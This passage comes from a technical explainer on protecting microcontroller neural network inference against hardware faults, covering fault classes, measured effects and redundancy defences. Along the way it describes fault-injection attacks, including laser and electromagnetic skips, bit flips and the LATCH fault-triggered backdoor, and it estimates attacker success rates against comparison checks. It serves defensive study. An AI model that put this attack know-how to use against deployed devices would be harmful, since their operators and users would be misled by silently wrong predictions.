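# Software redundancy and data encoding against instruction skips and data corruption in neural network inference

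## How a neural network runs as a program, and the classes of fault

Software redundancy and data encoding let a program detect hardware errors or keep them from doing harm. Redundancy means doing part of the work more than once. Encoding means storing numbers in a form in which most errors produce an invalid value. Both techniques are older than modern machine learning. Researchers now apply them to neural networks, which increasingly run on small processors in wearable health monitors and factory sensors, where anyone who can pick up the device has physical access to the hardware.

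A neural network is a function with many stored constants, called weights, which are set during training. Inference means running the trained network on an input, such as a photograph, to get a prediction, such as "shirt". The processor runs inference like any other program, reading numbers, multiplying and adding them, and writing the results. A fault is a hardware disturbance that makes the program compute something other than what its instructions specify.

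### The machine

Much of the research uses microcontrollers, which are complete computers on one chip. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such devices have kilobytes of memory and clocks in the megahertz range, two to three orders of magnitude below ordinary connected devices. A typical example is the 32-bit Arm Cortex-M4 used for the fault experiments in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023). It has 512 KB of flash memory, which keeps its contents without power and stores the program and the weights. Another 128 KB of working memory (SRAM) holds everything that changes during a run.

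The data that changes as the program runs is mostly activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In Google's software for running networks on microcontrollers, described in *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2020), the programmer sets aside one contiguous block of memory, the "arena", for these intermediate results. *TinySeg* (2024) explains that activations the program never needs at the same time can occupy the same bytes, so a byte that holds part of the first layer's output may later hold part of the third layer's.

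The processor does its arithmetic in registers, which are 32-bit storage cells inside the core. The Cortex-M4 has thirteen general-purpose registers, R0 to R12 (Arm, 2010). Another register, the program counter, holds the current place in the program, and a few single-bit flags record facts about the latest result, for example whether it was zero. An instruction is one elementary command, such as "load this byte" or "add these two registers". The processor fetches each instruction from memory, decodes it, executes it and stores the result, and a fault can occur at any of these steps.

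### One neuron in 8-bit arithmetic

Networks on such chips are usually quantised: they store weights and activations as 8-bit integers. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* relates a stored integer q to the real number r that it represents by

r = S × (q − Z)

where S is a scale and Z, the zero-point, is the integer that stands for zero. Weights run from −127 to 127 with Z = 0, activations from −128 to 127. Each neuron also has a bias, a constant added to its sum, and this gets 32 bits.

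*Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps of a layer. For each neuron, the program multiplies every incoming activation by its weight and adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator, since they would overflow 8 bits. It then adds the bias and scales the total down by a factor M, the product of the two input scales divided by the output scale. M is a fraction, but the program can apply it with an integer multiplication and a bit shift. If the total is still outside the 8-bit range, the program replaces it with the nearest value in that range. Finally, it applies the activation function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and stores the result as one byte.

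As an example, suppose a neuron has five inputs, all zero-points are 0, and M = 1/64. The activations are 40, 25, 60, 10 and 30, the weights are 50, −30, 20, 100 and −20, and the bias is 350. The products are 2000, −750, 1200, 1000 and −600. Adding the bias to their sum gives 3200, and multiplying by M gives 3200/64 = 50. ReLU leaves 50 unchanged, and the program writes it to the arena as one byte.

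The heart of this is a loop of multiply-accumulates. In assembly language, which writes one machine instruction per line, it can look like this:

```
loop: LDRSB r4, [r0], #1      ; load next activation, advance r0
      LDRSB r5, [r1], #1      ; load next weight, advance r1
      MLA   r6, r4, r5, r6    ; r6 = r6 + r4 × r5
      SUBS  r2, r2, #1        ; one pair fewer to go; set the flags
      BNE   loop              ; if r2 is not zero, go back to "loop"
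```

Before the loop starts, r0 and r1 hold the addresses of the activations and the weights, r2 holds the number of inputs (5), and r6 holds the bias. The last line is a branch, an instruction that changes which instruction runs next. One pass through the loop takes eight to ten clock cycles, based on the cycle counts in Santa Clara University's *ARM Cortex M4F Instruction Summary* (2020).

Production code does the same computation in larger steps. *CMSIS-NN* (Lai, Suda and Chandra, 2018) presents a library for Arm's processors that also starts the accumulator at the bias, but handles two products per instruction and computes several outputs in each loop. (The library now follows the TensorFlow Lite number format, according to Arm's documentation.) Implementations of ReLU vary even more. Jacob and colleagues fold it into the final clamp, Lai and colleagues build a bit mask from the signs,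 and the code that Gaine and colleagues examined compares each value with zero and branches around an instruction that would overwrite it. All three give the same answer when there is no fault, but a skipped branch can damage only the third, because the other two don't use a branch for ReLU.

In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, a small block of weights called a filter slides over the image, and the program computes a weighted sum at every position. A plain implementation uses six nested loops, over the filters, the rows and columns of the image, and the rows, columns and channels of the filter.

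The final layer produces one score per class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Google's format stores these in 8 bits too, with scale 1/256 and zero-point −128, so 0.67 is stored as 42. The program then picks the class with the largest value. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so an error earlier in the computation changes the chosen class only if it changes which score is largest.

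### Where faults come from

Radiation is the oldest known source of faults. A charged particle strikes a circuit and flips a bit. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the field, traces the literature back to a 1975 report of four such upsets in 17 years of satellite operation. It also mentions a voting system that counted 4096 extra votes, an amount that one flipped bit can add to a binary counter. Ageing slows transistors until signals sometimes arrive too late. A voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply, can make the circuit capture a value before it is ready, and a clock glitch can do the same by shortening a clock cycle. An electromagnetic pulse upsets the voltages in one region of the chip. A laser is more precise and can change individual bits. Rowhammer needs no equipment, only a program that repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until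 cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. It affects DRAM, the main memory of phones and servers, so it threatens networks on larger machines more than those in the flash and SRAM of a microcontroller.

Radiation and ageing cause faults at random. Most of these faults hit something unimportant, and two of them will almost never damage two copies of a computation in the same way. An adversary who injects faults chooses the place and the moment, and can try again after a failure. A defence that stops 99 per cent of random faults may therefore give little protection if an adversary can target the remaining one per cent.

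The number of faults an adversary can inject also matters. Work on cryptography normally assumes a single-fault adversary, and Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020), in *SNIFF*, apply this to networks as one fault per neuron computation. The first layer of the example network in *CMSIS-NN* computes 32,768 outputs, so such an adversary could inject 32,768 faults in that layer alone. Gaine and colleagues study the stricter case of one skipped instruction in a whole inference. Moro, Heydemann and colleagues (2014), in *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks*, judged it practical to repeat the same fault in two successive runs of an algorithm, and much harder, though possible, to hit two instructions a few clock cycles apart. The protection a defence gives against multiple faults therefore depends partly on how far apart it places its two copies.

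### Six classes of fault

To someone designing a defence, a fault's physical cause matters less than what the fault changes in the program, for how long and how often. The table defines six classes of fault by their effect and applies each to the neuron above, whose correct output is 50.

| Fault class | What happens | Example in the neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single skip | One instruction has no effect | The first MLA does nothing; the product 2000 is missing and the output is 19 |
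| Multiple skip | Several instructions in a row have no effect | Both loads of the third pass do nothing; the second product counts twice, the fifth never, and the output is 48 |
| Changed instruction | The processor executes a different instruction once | The first MLA acts as MLS, which subtracts; the total is negative and the output is 0 |
| Transient data corruption | A value is wrong in a register or on its way to or from memory | The weight 50 arrives in r5 as −78; the output is 0, and right again at the next inference |
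| Persistent data corruption | A value in memory is wrong until something rewrites it | The stored weight itself becomes −78, and every later inference uses it |
| Persistent code corruption | A bit of the stored program is wrong | BNE has become BEQ, "go back if zero"; every neuron that uses this loop stops after one product, in every run |

A skipped instruction can corrupt several terms, not just omit one. Suppose the load of the third weight is skipped. Register r5 still holds −30 from the previous pass, and r1 does not advance, so the remaining activations are multiplied by the wrong weights too. Three of the five products are wrong, but their errors nearly cancel, and the output is 47.

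The classes overlap. Moro and colleagues treat a skip as a special case of a changed instruction, because a replacement that changes no register that matters has the same effect as running nothing. In earlier experiments on a 32-bit Arm chip, they had seen pulses corrupt instructions on their way from memory. They wrote in 2014 that nobody had published a practical attack based on a controlled replacement, but Liu and colleagues cite laser experiments from 2020 that did control the replacement and bypassed existing defences. Changed instructions therefore need their own class. Wrong data also needs one, because *Electromagnetic fault injection* (2014) found that a pulse could disturb data transfers while leaving the instructions intact.

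The damage from transient data corruption varies widely. In *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software*, Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman (2020) show that a flipped bit in the result of an addition leaves one wrong bit, while a flipped bit in the address of a load makes the processor fetch a different byte, in which any number of bits may be wrong. The bit's position within a number matters as much. Flipping the top bit of the weight 50 gives −78 and reduces the neuron's output to 0, while flipping the lowest bit gives 51 and an output of 51.

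Transient errors can also become persistent. If a program copies its weights into working memory at start-up, one faulty read leaves a wrong weight there until the next restart. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) lists experiments in which a laser set a bit while the device was loading its model. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that earlier work on that accelerator had not examined whether faults outlast the disturbed inference.

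### A broken loop is an effect

Each of the six classes of fault can make the loop in the five-line fragment end too early, an effect that descriptions of attacks on networks often treat as a kind of fault in itself. Suppose the loop stops after its first pass, so that the accumulator holds 350 + 2000 = 2350 and the neuron outputs 37. A single skip of BNE does this, as does a multiple skip that removes both SUBS and BNE, or a BNE that the processor executes once as BEQ. The counter r2 may lose a bit and go from 5 (binary 101) to 1 (binary 001), which is transient data corruption. The same bit may flip in the memory location from which the program reads the length of the layer, in which case the loop ends early every time. The stored BNE may also have changed permanently to BEQ.

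The output is 37 in all six cases, but the remedies differ. A second copy of the branch instruction helps against a single skip but not against a wrong length in memory. The faults also differ in duration. *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025) points out that a skipped branch is a transient error that can affect one iteration of a loop and not the next, whereas a corrupted program goes wrong at every iteration. Loops can also run too long. If SUBS has no effect in the third pass, the count falls one behind and a sixth pass multiplies whatever bytes lie beyond the two arrays.

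How much computation is lost depends on which loop ends early. If the inner loop does, part of one neuron's computation is lost. In the loop over filters that Gaine and colleagues disassembled, skipping the closing branch leaves all the layer's remaining filters uncomputed. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* describes a case in softmax where the summation stopped after the first class and the outputs for all other classes stayed at zero.

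### Detecting, tolerating and correcting

A program detects a fault when a check fails and the program can stop, raise an alarm or restart. It tolerates a fault when its result is still correct, whether or not the fault is detected. It corrects a fault when it replaces the wrong value with the right one.

Suppose the program computes the neuron twice and gets 50 and 37. It has detected a fault, but it cannot tell which result is wrong. If it runs three times and gets 50, 37 and 50, a majority vote gives 50, and the program has tolerated the fault. According to Moro and colleagues, two runs with a comparison double the running time, and three runs with a vote triple it. Now suppose the weight in memory has been corrupted from 50 to −78. All three runs read the same bad byte and produce 0. Voting helps here only if the program keeps three separate copies of the weight, and the bad copy stays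 bad until the program overwrites it with 50, which is correction. If a wrong output passes every check, or there are no checks, the result is silent data corruption.

### From cryptography to neural networks

Most defences against deliberate faults come from cryptography, because the attacks were first developed there. In 1997 Boneh and others showed that errors in a cryptographic computation can reveal the secret key. For some ciphers, an attacker can work out the key by comparing a correct encrypted message with a faulty one. Because a single wrong result may reveal the key, programmers had good reason to use two or three times the computation to prevent its release. The duplicated runs and redundant instruction sequences now used on networks date from that effort. Arithmetic codes and checksums come from earlier, general work on fault-tolerant computers.

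A network is harder to protect than a cipher, partly because it runs for many more operations. AES-128, a standard cipher, puts 16 bytes through ten rounds. The example network of Lai and colleagues, a small one that sorts tiny colour pictures into ten classes, needs 24.7 million operations per picture, or about 12 million multiply-accumulates. In the simple loop above, the branch instruction would execute some 12 million times. Gaine and colleagues see this as the main difficulty for defences, because inference code is so long and full of loops that local checks, including redundant ones, can add prohibitive overhead. A program can also check a cipher's output by decrypting it and comparing the result with the original message, but it can't run a network layer backwards once ReLU has turned every negative value into zero.

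Memory is also limited, so such a board has little room for second copies of data. Lai and colleagues' network has 87 KB of weights and 55 KB of activations, and it fits on their board only because the program rearranges the image a few columns at a time. Rearranging the whole image at once would have taken 332 KB.

Neural networks also tolerate small errors. Rounding every weight and activation to 8 bits changes nearly all the numbers in a network, yet in work by Lai and colleagues it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, from 80.3 to 79.9 per cent. An output of 47 or 48 instead of 50 will often make no difference to the chosen class. Many faults therefore need no defence, but checking for the others is harder. In cryptography any mismatch is a reason to stop, whereas a test for exact equality in a network would also stop the program over a 51 that should have been a 50. A more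 lenient test needs a threshold set low enough to catch the errors that do change the prediction.

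## What one fault does to a prediction

Every defence takes extra time or memory, so it helps to know which faults change a prediction. Gaine and colleagues measured how skipped instructions affect predictions on a Cortex-M4, using electromagnetic pulses and a laser to cause the skips. Later experiments cover corrupted weights, faults that last for many inferences, and networks that an adversary altered before delivery.

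### Skipped instructions in a clothing classifier

The network in these tests classifies 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images from Fashion-MNIST, a standard test dataset, into ten kinds of clothing. It starts with two convolutional layers, with 32 and 48 filters. Each applies ReLU and then pooling, which keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. Two fully connected layers follow, with 24 and 10 neurons, and each neuron uses all the outputs of the previous layer. Of the network's 70,914 weights and biases, the first convolutional layer has 320 and the first fully connected layer has 56,472.

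At full precision the network classified 91 per cent of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. The 8-bit version on the board scored lower, between 77 and 88 per cent on random sets of 100 pictures, partly because the library's arithmetic sometimes overflowed. Gaine and colleagues ran their fault tests on the set that scored 77 per cent, after finding that other sets gave similar results. Each picture in that set of 100 counts for one percentage point, so a difference of two or three points means little.

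If a fault skips the branch that closes the loop over the 32 filters in the first convolutional layer, the device doesn't compute the remaining filters, and the memory reserved for their outputs still holds those for the previous picture. If the loop ends after the first filter, 31 of the 32 feature maps (the grids of numbers that the filters produce) come from the previous picture, and the device repeats its previous prediction. In the laser test on the first filter, accuracy fell to 10 per cent. Either random guessing or repeating the previous prediction would give this figure, since with ten equally common classes the previous picture has the same label as the current one about one time in ten.

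This matters most where one prediction closely follows another. Gaine and colleagues give the example of an identity-checking device that accepts an unauthorised person straight after an authorised one. The next undisturbed inference overwrites the evidence, although a program that measured its own running time could detect that the layer had finished early. They recommend clearing the memory between inferences. That removes the previous picture but does not supply the missing filters, so the later layers would receive almost the same numbers for every picture and probably give the same answer each time. Something similar happened in their simulation of the CMSIS-NN library, where one skip in the loop over the filters led to 98 of 100 pictures being labelled "T-shirt". They do not explain the result, but nearly constant input to the later layers is a plausible cause.

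Leaving the loop later did much less harm. From the 17th filter onwards, accuracy stayed between 75 and 82 per cent, even when almost half the filters had not run. Gaine and colleagues suggest that the network has more filters than it needs and that the early ones capture most of the useful features. Yet when they simulated the loss of a single filter, accuracy fell by up to 20 per cent, depending on the filter, so the number of lost operations is a poor predictor of the damage.

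Faults in the first fully connected layer had a different effect. The table shows the percentage accuracy for each kind of fault in that layer.

| Fault | Simulation | Laser | Electromagnetic pulse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Bias of neuron 0 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Bias of neuron 1 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
| Bias of neuron 2 | 40 | 41 | 56 |
| Bias of neuron 3 | 28 | 28 | 35 |
| ReLU | 74 | 74 | 61 |

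In the simulated bias fault, the program starts a neuron's sum from a memory address instead of the bias. Addresses on this chip are above 100 million, while the sum of the neuron's 2,352 products stays between about -38 million and 38 million. The total is therefore far too large for any input image, and the program clamps it to 127, the highest signed 8-bit value.

The final layer then multiplies this 127 by one weight for each class. Suppose the neuron normally outputs 20, and its weights are 90 for "T-shirt" and 10 for "coat". It normally adds 1800 to the T-shirt score and 200 to the coat score, a difference of 1600. When its output is stuck at 127, it adds 11,430 and 1270, a difference of 10,160. The fault favors the same classes for every picture, which explains why a fault in the first neuron's bias produced the label "T-shirt" about half the time. Other wrong values that the electromagnetic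 pulses left in the biases were usually less harmful. In simulation, resetting any value beyond ±2048 restored the original accuracy for all four neurons.

The ReLU fault skips the instruction that replaces a negative value with zero, so a neuron might output −30 instead of 0. The fault has no effect on pictures for which the neuron's sum is positive, and for the others the error is only as large as the negative value. The bias fault sets the neuron to its maximum for every picture. Gaine and colleagues also cite earlier simulations, based on laser experiments with an 8-bit chip, in which attacks on activation functions succeeded reasonably often only when faults hit more than half the neurons in a layer.

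The electromagnetic result for ReLU, 61 per cent, differs from the simulation. The pulses also turned some positive values into zeros, which the simulation of a plain skip could not reproduce. Simulation alone would have underestimated the damage from electromagnetic pulses, the cheaper of the two methods.

### Number formats

In the clothing classifier, every value is back within 8 bits before it reaches the next layer, which limits how large an error can be. Floating-point numbers have a much wider range. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is

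v = ± 2^(e − 127) × 1.f

where e is the exponent and f the fraction. The weight 0.5 has e = 126. Flipping the top exponent bit makes e = 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. The same accident in an 8-bit weight turns 50 into −78. Some floating-point patterns also stand for "not a number" (NaN), and any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN.

*Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) reported that flipped exponent bits, especially the highest, cause the indiscriminate damage. It also found positive weights more vulnerable than negative ones, because a huge negative weight usually leads to a negative sum, which ReLU replaces with zero. The exceptions were the first and last layers, where weights of both signs were vulnerable.

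Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, tested 16 models by flipping the same bit position throughout a set of intermediate results. In 16-bit floating point, even the most sensitive model stayed within its quality limit when any one of the lowest six bits was flipped, so by this measure all six could stay unprotected. Quality fell abruptly at higher bit positions. With faults in one per cent of the numbers, flipping one exponent bit raised Llama-3 8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, from 6.64 to 7.01, while flipping the next higher bit raised it to 98.6.

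An electromagnetic pulse can corrupt many bits at once. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) stored parts of four image classifiers in a 4 MB memory chip, disturbed the chip with one electromagnetic pulse, and ran the damaged networks on an undisturbed graphics processor. On average, a pulse changed between 6 and 7.5 per cent of the bits, or at least two million. The table shows the percentage of 4096 pictures that some of the 352 damaged networks classified correctly. Guessing among the 1000 classes would score 0.1 per cent.

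| Network and weight format | No fault | Fault in first part | Fault in middle | Fault in last part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.84 |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2 | 0.15 | 68.14 | 54.13 |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2 | 0.07 | 65.03 | 20.21 |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2 | 0.15 | 5.20 | 49.10 |
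| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 6.37 |

In the 32-bit format, about 1.3 per cent of the weights in a damaged block (some 13,000) became NaN, and others grew to around 10^38. Breier and colleagues conclude that 8-bit integers offer the best compromise between accuracy and resistance to faults, because no integer weight can leave its range.

Two details weaken this conclusion. First, the good results for the middle of VGG-11 depend on the size of that part. One layer there takes up 98 MB in 8-bit form, and the researchers estimate that a pulse changed only about 0.6 per cent of its weights, whereas the early convolutional layers fit inside one 4 MB block. Second, the pulses tended to set nearly all the bits of a byte. Breier and colleagues treat the resulting bytes as maximal values, but in the signed 8-bit format they describe, these bytes represent −1 and −2. Many of the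 faults therefore reduced a weight almost to zero, which is about the mildest change possible. A pulse that mainly flipped top bits might have harmed the integer networks more. Even with the favourable pattern observed, damage to the first part reduced every network in the table to chance level.

### Faults that outlast one inference

The repeated prediction disappears at the next undisturbed inference, but other faults persist. The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB accelerator. A host computer loads a network onto it once and then sends it pictures. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* reports 1536 trials at a sensitive spot on the chip, each with one pulse and 512 pictures.

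Accuracy fell from above 70 per cent to below 5 per cent in 18 to 31 per cent of the trials, depending on the network and the timing of the pulse. It stayed that low until the host reloaded the network, which restored accuracy in every case. Until then, the host software received each wrong prediction as a normal result. In another 12 to 40 per cent of the trials, the device stopped working properly. This failure is easier to handle because a simple timer can detect that no valid answer has arrived.

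Half the pulses came while the device was idle with a network already loaded, and these caused lasting collapses about as often as pulses during inference. Checking the network only at load time is therefore not enough. The study suggests periodically classifying a known picture and comparing the answer with a stored one. This limits how long a collapse can go unnoticed, but predictions made between checks may still be wrong.

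The researchers recorded the complete outputs for 22 of the collapses. In 12 of them, the device gave every picture the same label, and many scores were at the limit of the number format. A check on the size of the scores would detect these collapses. In the other 10, the scores were of normal size and the device still used about 350 different labels, compared with about 640 before the fault, but only 23 per cent of its predictions matched those of the intact network. The researchers could not determine whether the pulses had damaged weights, instructions or configuration data, so a checksum over the weights might not detect every collapse. All the results come from a single device.

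Radiation can have a similar effect. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) exposed a small computer with a neural network accelerator to a proton beam while it classified pictures from a pool of ten. In one block of 100 inferences, the first 61 predictions were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the pictures showed a bird. The computer kept producing predictions at the usual rate, and the system log, a limited memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. The errors ended when a scheduled reload rewrote the accelerator's configuration and the network's weights, and they might have continued much longer without it. The test also produced seven interruptions of service and one shorter series of wrong predictions, so silent errors were less common than interruptions.

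### Tolerance of errors and deliberate faults

Networks tolerate rounding and the loss of many filters, and this tolerance is partly a defence against random faults. The experiments with the Neural Compute Stick show that it helps little when an attacker chooses where to strike. Pulses at 2750 random points above the idle device caused only three clear collapses, about 0.1 per cent. At the sensitive spot, 18 to 29 per cent of pulses to an idle device caused a clear collapse.

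A network's tolerance of rounding is also weak evidence that it will tolerate flipped bits. Mubarik and colleagues found that bit flips damaged an image generator's pictures far more than random noise of the same variance. Noise changes many numbers slightly, whereas a flipped exponent bit can change one number enormously.

An adversary can exploit even a fault that is normally harmless. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* presents an attack called LATCH, which uses a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network before it reaches its user. In the main experiments, the fault changes one byte in a feature map to 127, and an ordinary network keeps its normal accuracy. A network with the backdoor works normally without the fault, classifying between 97 and 99 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, but the altered byte makes it choose the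 class that the adversary selected in advance.

On a Cortex-M4, electromagnetic pulses produced the required byte in 6 to 20 per cent of attempts, and voltage glitches produced it in almost all attempts. Whenever the byte changed, the network assigned every test picture to the attacker's chosen class. The attack is demanding because the adversary must tamper with the training data or the finished weights and later reach the device. The backdoor is hard to detect beforehand. When it was in the second convolutional layer, only one of four standard detection methods found it in the network for digits, and none found it in a network for small colour pictures. Most of these methods look for a trigger in the input picture, and LATCH does not put one there.

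This result rules out the common shortcut of measuring how much each fault lowers a network's accuracy and protecting only against the harmful ones. The measurement holds only for the network tested, and a prepared network can give the same byte a different meaning. A range check would not help either, because 127 is a valid activation. To detect the change, a program has to check whether the byte is the correct result of the computation, for example by computing it again.

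## Repeating a computation and comparing the results

The most direct way to check a result is to compute it again. In double execution, a program runs the same computation twice on the same input and stops if the results differ. In triple execution, it runs the computation three times and takes a majority vote, so it can continue with the correct value after one faulty run. Neither method depends on what the network does.

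A processor always gets the same integers from the same instructions and data, so the program can test for exact equality and needs no threshold. For the neuron from the first section, whose correct output is 50, double execution looks like this:

```
first  = neuron(activations, weights)   ; 50
second = neuron(activations, weights)   ; 19, because a fault skipped one MLA
if first != second: stop
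output = first
```

### Comparing and voting

In *SNIFF*, Breier and colleagues say that N executions cover up to N − 1 faults, because an adversary has to hit the same instruction in every run. This is true if the program compares all the results and stops at any difference. Three runs can then detect two faults, since the one correct result will differ from the faulty ones. A majority vote over three runs tolerates only one fault. If two faulty runs both return 37 and the correct run returns 50, the vote selects 37.

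Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*, take the majority vote with the Boyer-Moore algorithm, which keeps one candidate and a counter. When the counter is zero, the next result becomes the candidate and the counter goes to one. Otherwise the counter goes up if the next result equals the candidate and down if it doesn't. For the results 50, 37 and 50, the algorithm ends with 50. For 50, 37 and 19 it ends with 19, although no value has a majority, so the program should make a second pass to count how often the candidate occurs. Erata and colleagues also advise logging an error whenever the results are not all equal, even if one has a majority.

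A program can do the third run only if the results of the first two disagree, so it runs the computation just twice unless a fault occurs.

### A whole inference, a layer or one operation

The program can compare the final scores, the outputs of each layer or the result of each operation. Comparing final scores needs the least memory. For the clothing classifier that Gaine and colleagues tested, the program has to keep the ten scores from the first run. It also has to keep a copy of the 784-byte picture, because later layers may overwrite the original.

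A program that runs the network twice should compare the scores, not just the chosen label, because two different faults can easily produce the same label but will rarely produce the same ten scores. In the tests by Gaine and colleagues, one fault made the network label about half the pictures "T-shirt", and another did so for nearly all of them. If one of these faults hit the first run and the other hit the second, the labels could agree about half the time.

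If the program compares results after each layer, it finds an error sooner and has to repeat only that layer. The first convolutional layer of the clothing classifier produces 25,088 bytes, so a second copy of its output would fill about a fifth of the board's working memory. The program can avoid storing a second copy by recomputing each output byte and immediately comparing it with the one already in memory. The layer's input must then stay intact until the check is finished, which rules out some of the memory sharing that makes networks fit on such boards.

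Repeating only some layers can add little computation. The classifier needs about 3 million multiply-accumulates per picture, 91 per cent of them in the second convolutional layer. Repeating all the other layers would add only 9 per cent to the multiplications and would cover the parts that Gaine and colleagues attacked, but it would not cover the layer where LATCH, the backdoor attack from the previous section, was hardest to detect.

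Repeating each operation puts the two copies only a few instructions apart. This makes it harder for an adversary to hit each copy separately, but a single long disturbance is more likely to affect both. Repeating each operation also leaves more of the program unchecked, as the table shows for single faults that change the compared result.

| Single fault | Inference repeated | Each layer repeated | Each multiply-accumulate repeated |
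| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One product is wrong | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A register is wrong before both copies of a multiply-accumulate | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| The loop over filters ends early in the first run | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| An activation changes in memory between two layers | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| A pixel changes before the first run | Missed | Missed | Missed |
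| A stored weight or instruction changes before the first run | Missed | Missed | Missed |

When the loop over filters ends early, neither copy of the remaining multiply-accumulates runs, so the program has nothing to compare. Also duplicating the loop's branch instruction, which the next section covers, prevents this for a single instruction skip.

### The edges of the protected region

The protected region is the part of a computation that the program actually does twice. An earlier fault affects both copies, which is why all three runs agreed on 0 in the first section's example of a corrupted weight. For the same reason, more repetitions do not help against any persistent corruption of data or code. The accelerator that kept giving wrong answers until its host reloaded the network would probably have given the same wrong answer twice if the host had sent each picture twice.

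Reading the weights again for each run helps against a fault that corrupts a weight as it is loaded from memory. If the byte in memory is still 50 and only one load returns −78, the other run gets the right value. A program loses this benefit if it loads a weight once and uses the same register for both copies of the multiplication.

The comparison and the code after it are also outside the region. A fault that skips only the comparison does no harm, because both results are correct. If another fault corrupts the first run, however, skipping the comparison lets the wrong result through, so the adversary doesn't have to produce the same wrong value twice. After the comparison, a single fault can corrupt the output. In the four-line program above, a fault in the last line can change or lose a value that has passed the check. A program can reduce this risk by reading the stored output back and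 comparing it again.

### The chance of two hits

An adversary who corrupts only the computation must hit both runs to get a wrong result past the comparison. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, the study that presents LATCH, an electromagnetic pulse changed a chosen pixel as intended in 34.3 per cent of attempts on an unprotected program. If attempts on two runs succeed independently, both succeed with probability 0.343², or about 0.118. The two hits must also produce the same wrong value. The table assumes that the adversary attacks every run and that every hit produces the same wrong value.

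| Defence | Formula | Chance that a wrong result passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run | p | 34.3% |
| Two runs, comparison | p² | 11.8% |
| Three runs, majority vote | 3p²(1 − p) + p³ | 27.2% |
| Three runs, all must agree | p³ | 4.0% |

A vote therefore gives this adversary more than twice the chance of success that a comparison of two runs does, even though it takes 50% more time. Voting suits random faults, where two bad runs in succession are very unlikely and it is useful for the device to keep working, but stopping when two runs disagree is safer against deliberate faults.

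Comparing two runs misses a fault only if both produce the same wrong value, and how likely that is depends on the fault. With one form of voltage glitch, the LATCH experiments changed a pixel from 0 to 71, 79 or 95 in different trials. If the three values were equally likely, two glitches would match one time in three. But an adversary can look for a fault that gives the same value every time, as the LATCH researchers did for their main attack. Voltage glitches on one convolutional layer succeeded in 99.9 per cent of attempts. If an adversary could glitch a second run with the same, independent chance of success, both glitches would succeed 99.8 per cent of the time.

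The assumption that hits on the two runs are independent may not hold. A well-placed probe raises the chance of a hit in both runs, and one long disturbance can span two neighbouring copies. In the extreme case, the second hit succeeds whenever the first does, and the chance that both succeed stays at 34.3 per cent, the same as for a single hit.

The adversary's chance of success also depends on how the device responds to an alarm. If each of the two faults succeeds independently with a probability of 34.3 per cent, both succeed in 11.8 per cent of attempts. Exactly one succeeds in 45.1 per cent, and the comparison raises an alarm. If the device shuts down permanently at the first alarm, the adversary's chance of ever succeeding is 0.118/(0.118 + 0.451), or 21 per cent. If it only restarts, the adversary can keep trying and needs 8.5 attempts on average. *SNIFF* suggests randomly varying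 the time between executions, which makes it harder to reproduce the same fault in each.

### Old data in the buffers

Two runs that use the same memory are not fully independent, even when the faults affecting them are independent. In the clothing classifier, if the device leaves the first loop over the filters too early, it repeats its previous prediction because the old feature maps are still in memory. Suppose the previous picture showed a shirt, the current one shows a coat, and the program runs each inference twice. The table shows what happens if one or both runs leave the loop after the first filter.

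| First run | Second run | Predictions | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Complete | Coat, coat | Passes, correct |
| Ends early | Complete | Shirt, coat | Alarm |
| Complete | Ends early | Coat, coat | Passes, correct |
| Ends early | Ends early | Shirt, shirt | Passes, wrong |

In the third case, the second run skips nearly all the work of the first layer and still gets the right answer, because the first run left the coat's feature maps in memory. This is harmless here, but the second run can reuse errors in the same way. If a fault corrupts the twentieth feature map in the first run and the second run exits the loop after the first filter, both runs use the same corrupted map. The adversary then doesn't have to produce the same wrong value twice.

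Clearing the buffers between the two runs removes this problem. If both runs end early, the first still predicts "shirt", but the second gets zeros in place of the 31 missing feature maps and will probably predict something else. Gaine and colleagues also recommend clearing memory between inferences, but if the program writes zeros before both runs, two runs that end early get the same zeros and agree on the same wrong label. A program can prevent this by filling the buffers with one value before the first run and a different value before the second. Missing feature maps then differ between the runs, and comparing the layer's outputs detects them even if the final labels match.

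### Repetition on randomised inputs

If an adversary can cause the same fault twice, it helps to make the two computations different. The simplest example is a function that returns its input unchanged. For any random number r,

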